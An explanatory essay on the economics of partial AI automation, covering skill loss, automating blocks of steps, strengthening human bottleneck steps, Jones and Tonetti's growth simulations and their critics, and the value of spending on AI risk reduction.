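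A second reason is the loss of skills that Bainbridge described in industrial plants. Pilots, surgeons and research assistants learn by doing work that AI could take over. If a hospital automates routine cases while it still needs experts for difficult ones, it may run out of experts. It will also have fewer people who can judge whether the machine is ready to work alone.

Autor and Manyika's example of automating too early is a General Motors factory that opened in Saginaw, Michigan, in 1984. It had so many robots that the company expected to need almost no workers. The robots put Buick bumpers on Cadillacs and sprayed paint on each other, and General Motors closed the factory in 1992. One factory with 1980s robots is weak evidence about today's AI, but companies can make the same mistake with any technology if they automate a whole job when machines can do only part of it.

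Driverless taxis fit Autor and Manyika's argument less well. Waymo gave up shared driving, as they would have advised, but it kept improving its imperfect automated driver instead of building a tool to help human drivers. Imperfect automation can therefore be a first step to full automation, provided that specialists, not the public, supervise it.

Autor and Manyika wrote in August 2025 that AI would probably not be ready to work without people for most of the next decade, though in some jobs it already does. In diagnosis, doctors who consulted a language model usually did worse than the model alone on the same written cases. Collaboration is therefore the better choice while people are clearly ahead of the machine at a step, but not after the machine overtakes them. An organisation has to keep testing the machine without human help to know when that happens.

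### Automating a whole block

Another way to avoid awkward mixtures of human and machine work is to automate several connected steps at once. Demirer and colleagues showed that a run of neighbouring automated steps needs only one human check, and Trammell showed that a worker who keeps half of a cluster of related tasks may gain nothing from automating the other half. Feigenbaum and Gross add a historical argument. Economists have long known that a firm's activities depend on one another, so a change that would be an improvement by itself can reduce the value of the whole if the other activities stay the same.

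A barcode scanner at the checkout saves a little time, but shops got the full benefit of barcodes only once they also had software to track stock and suppliers had printed codes on their packages. When the US tax agency automated the processing of tax returns, it changed procedures across the agency at the same time.

Other technologies needed no such changes. Farmers could plant hybrid maize without changing much else, and doctors could prescribe antibiotics without reorganising their practices. The case for automating steps in blocks therefore depends on how many other tasks each step interacts with. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest looking for tasks where work already piles up, since these often interact with many others.

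An organisation that waits until a whole block is ready gives up the gains from the steps that are ready now. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this loss is small at first. A firm switches a task to machines when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate the difference at 3.6 percent or more a year across American business as a whole.

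Suppose a step makes up 10 percent of a chain's cost, and machines have just become as cheap as people for it. If the firm waits a year, the chain costs about 0.35 percent more than if it had automated the step immediately. After five years, the difference is about 1.6 percent. If the step has expensive handovers on both sides, waiting to automate it together with the neighbouring steps is probably worth it.

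This holds only if the firm considers the machine as soon as it becomes competitive. A chatbot that costs a tenth as much as a phone agent is far past that point when it goes on sale, and each year the firm waits, it forgoes savings equal to most of the step's cost. Firms also cannot put off automation indefinitely. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American business had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of its productivity growth since then would have been lost. The figure falls to 57 percent if tasks are even harder to substitute for each other than they assume.

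Automating a whole block of steps at once makes failures harder to trace, as when Pittsburgh's children's hospital changed its ordering software and its drug supply together. A failed block also stops more of the service than a failed step. AT&T limited this risk by automating all the local switching in one city while other cities kept their operators. A hospital group or a company with several terminals could do the same by starting at one site.

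### Strengthening the human steps first

A manager can ask which remaining step will hold back the rest and improve that one first, instead of asking which steps to automate. Suppose people in an office write 8 reports a day and can check up to 10. The office buys a machine that writes 16 a day. Training more reviewers would take a month and raise the number of reports they can check to 20 a day.

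If the machine starts first, the office delivers 10 reports a day during that month, and the backlog grows by 6 a day, reaching 120 after 20 working days. Once the new reviewers start, the backlog shrinks by 4 a day, so clearing it takes another 30 working days. If the reviewers start first, the office delivers only 8 reports a day for the month, and the new reviewers have little to do. When the machine starts, output rises to 16 a day and no backlog forms.

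The office that waits completes 40 fewer reports in the first month, but none of its reports get stuck for weeks. The quick start may well be better for marketing copy, but a hospital handling medical scans would probably prefer to pay for the idle reviewers.

Hiring early also makes economic sense. Jones argues that the weak links in a chain are scarce, so the people who do that work earn more as machines take over the other steps. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. The United States now has more radiologists than it did then, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do more than read scans, and the rest of their work became more valuable. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, hospitals would now be competing for too few radiologists.

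In the study by McElheran and colleagues, much of the loss at older factories came from dropping good practices. This suggests a cheaper form of the same strategy, in which a firm begins by keeping the good practices it already has. Commonwealth Bank instead announced job cuts before it knew how many calls would remain for staff.

A manager may strengthen the wrong step. Before the organisation hires anyone, a small trial would show how long people need to check the machine's work. Machines may also soon take over a step that the organisation has just paid to strengthen. Training a radiologist takes years, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how long hospitals will need people to do the work.

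### How long the mixed period lasts

Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast tasks have been automated in the American economy. They asked ChatGPT to list tasks that businesses have always needed and to judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in 1950, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Since 2000 the share left to people has shrunk by about 1.7 percent a year, which would halve it in about 40 years. A language model's judgement of the past is a weak basis for such figures, as the researchers acknowledge by testing what happens if the true rate is half as high.

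They then simulated the future under two assumptions, with σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3:

| | Machines improve as in the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Without limit before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

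*Simulations by Jones and Tonetti, March 2026. Jones's slides from May 2026 put growth in the fast case at 13% by 2040.*

Automation speeds up in both cases because it produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. The remaining human steps slow this process down. If people always have to do 5 percent of tasks, even infinitely productive machines in the other 95 percent raise output only about 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at half a percent a year.

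They suggest that people may be needed for decades in some tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Jones also points out that driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for them in the American desert.

#### Critics who expect a shorter wait

Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but argues that their data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to reflect AI systems that can apply what they learn from one task to another. On this view, the weak links after 2030 would be things like energy supply.

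Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model leaves out several ways AI could speed things up. New ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in practice firms would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no digital workers, which firms could add much faster than the human workforce grows, and no way for AI to improve itself specifically. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

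To see what the dispute means for a single service, suppose the service is a chain of five human steps, each with the same independent chance per year of becoming automatable. At 4 percent a year, Jones and Tonetti's starting rate for the computer industry, the first step becomes automatable after five years on average, and the last after 57. At 30 percent a year, the first takes eight months on average and the last nearly eight years. Whatever the rate, the last step takes about 11 times as long as the first, so for most of that time machines can do some steps but not others.

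The calculation assumes that each step is a separate problem. If the same general AI can do all five, they could be automated almost together, and the period of partial automation would be short even if it took a long time to begin. This is the main disagreement between Jones and Tonetti and their critics. Jones and Tonetti's estimates come from machines that each did one job, such as tractors and welding robots. Language models can already write, answer calls and diagnose written cases, which supports the critics' view of work on a screen. Bedside care and repairs need robots, for which the evidence is thinner.

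Organisations also add delays. The US Department of Veterans Affairs chose its new health record system in 2017 and plans to finish installing it in 2031. Even if AI were ready to automate every step, it would still have to go through rollouts like this.

#### Harms that do not wait

Jones warns that the weak links that delay the benefits of automation may also make harms arrive sooner. For example, a criminal could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. The criminal would not need the bank or laboratory to have automated its other steps.

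Automating slowly does not protect a service from attackers who use the newest AI. A hospital that keeps paper prescriptions until 2035 still has networked pumps, payroll and email that attackers can target today. If the hospital also puts off security work until it automates, the delay makes it less safe.

Jones has estimated how much protection against the risks of AI might be worth. American agencies often value preventing a death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of dying is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's income per head. If AI posed that risk over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it could be justified. The estimate leaves out how well the spending would work, and nobody knows whether 1 percent is the right figure. Jones thinks it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion a year, and suggests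 that a tax on AI chips could help pay for it.
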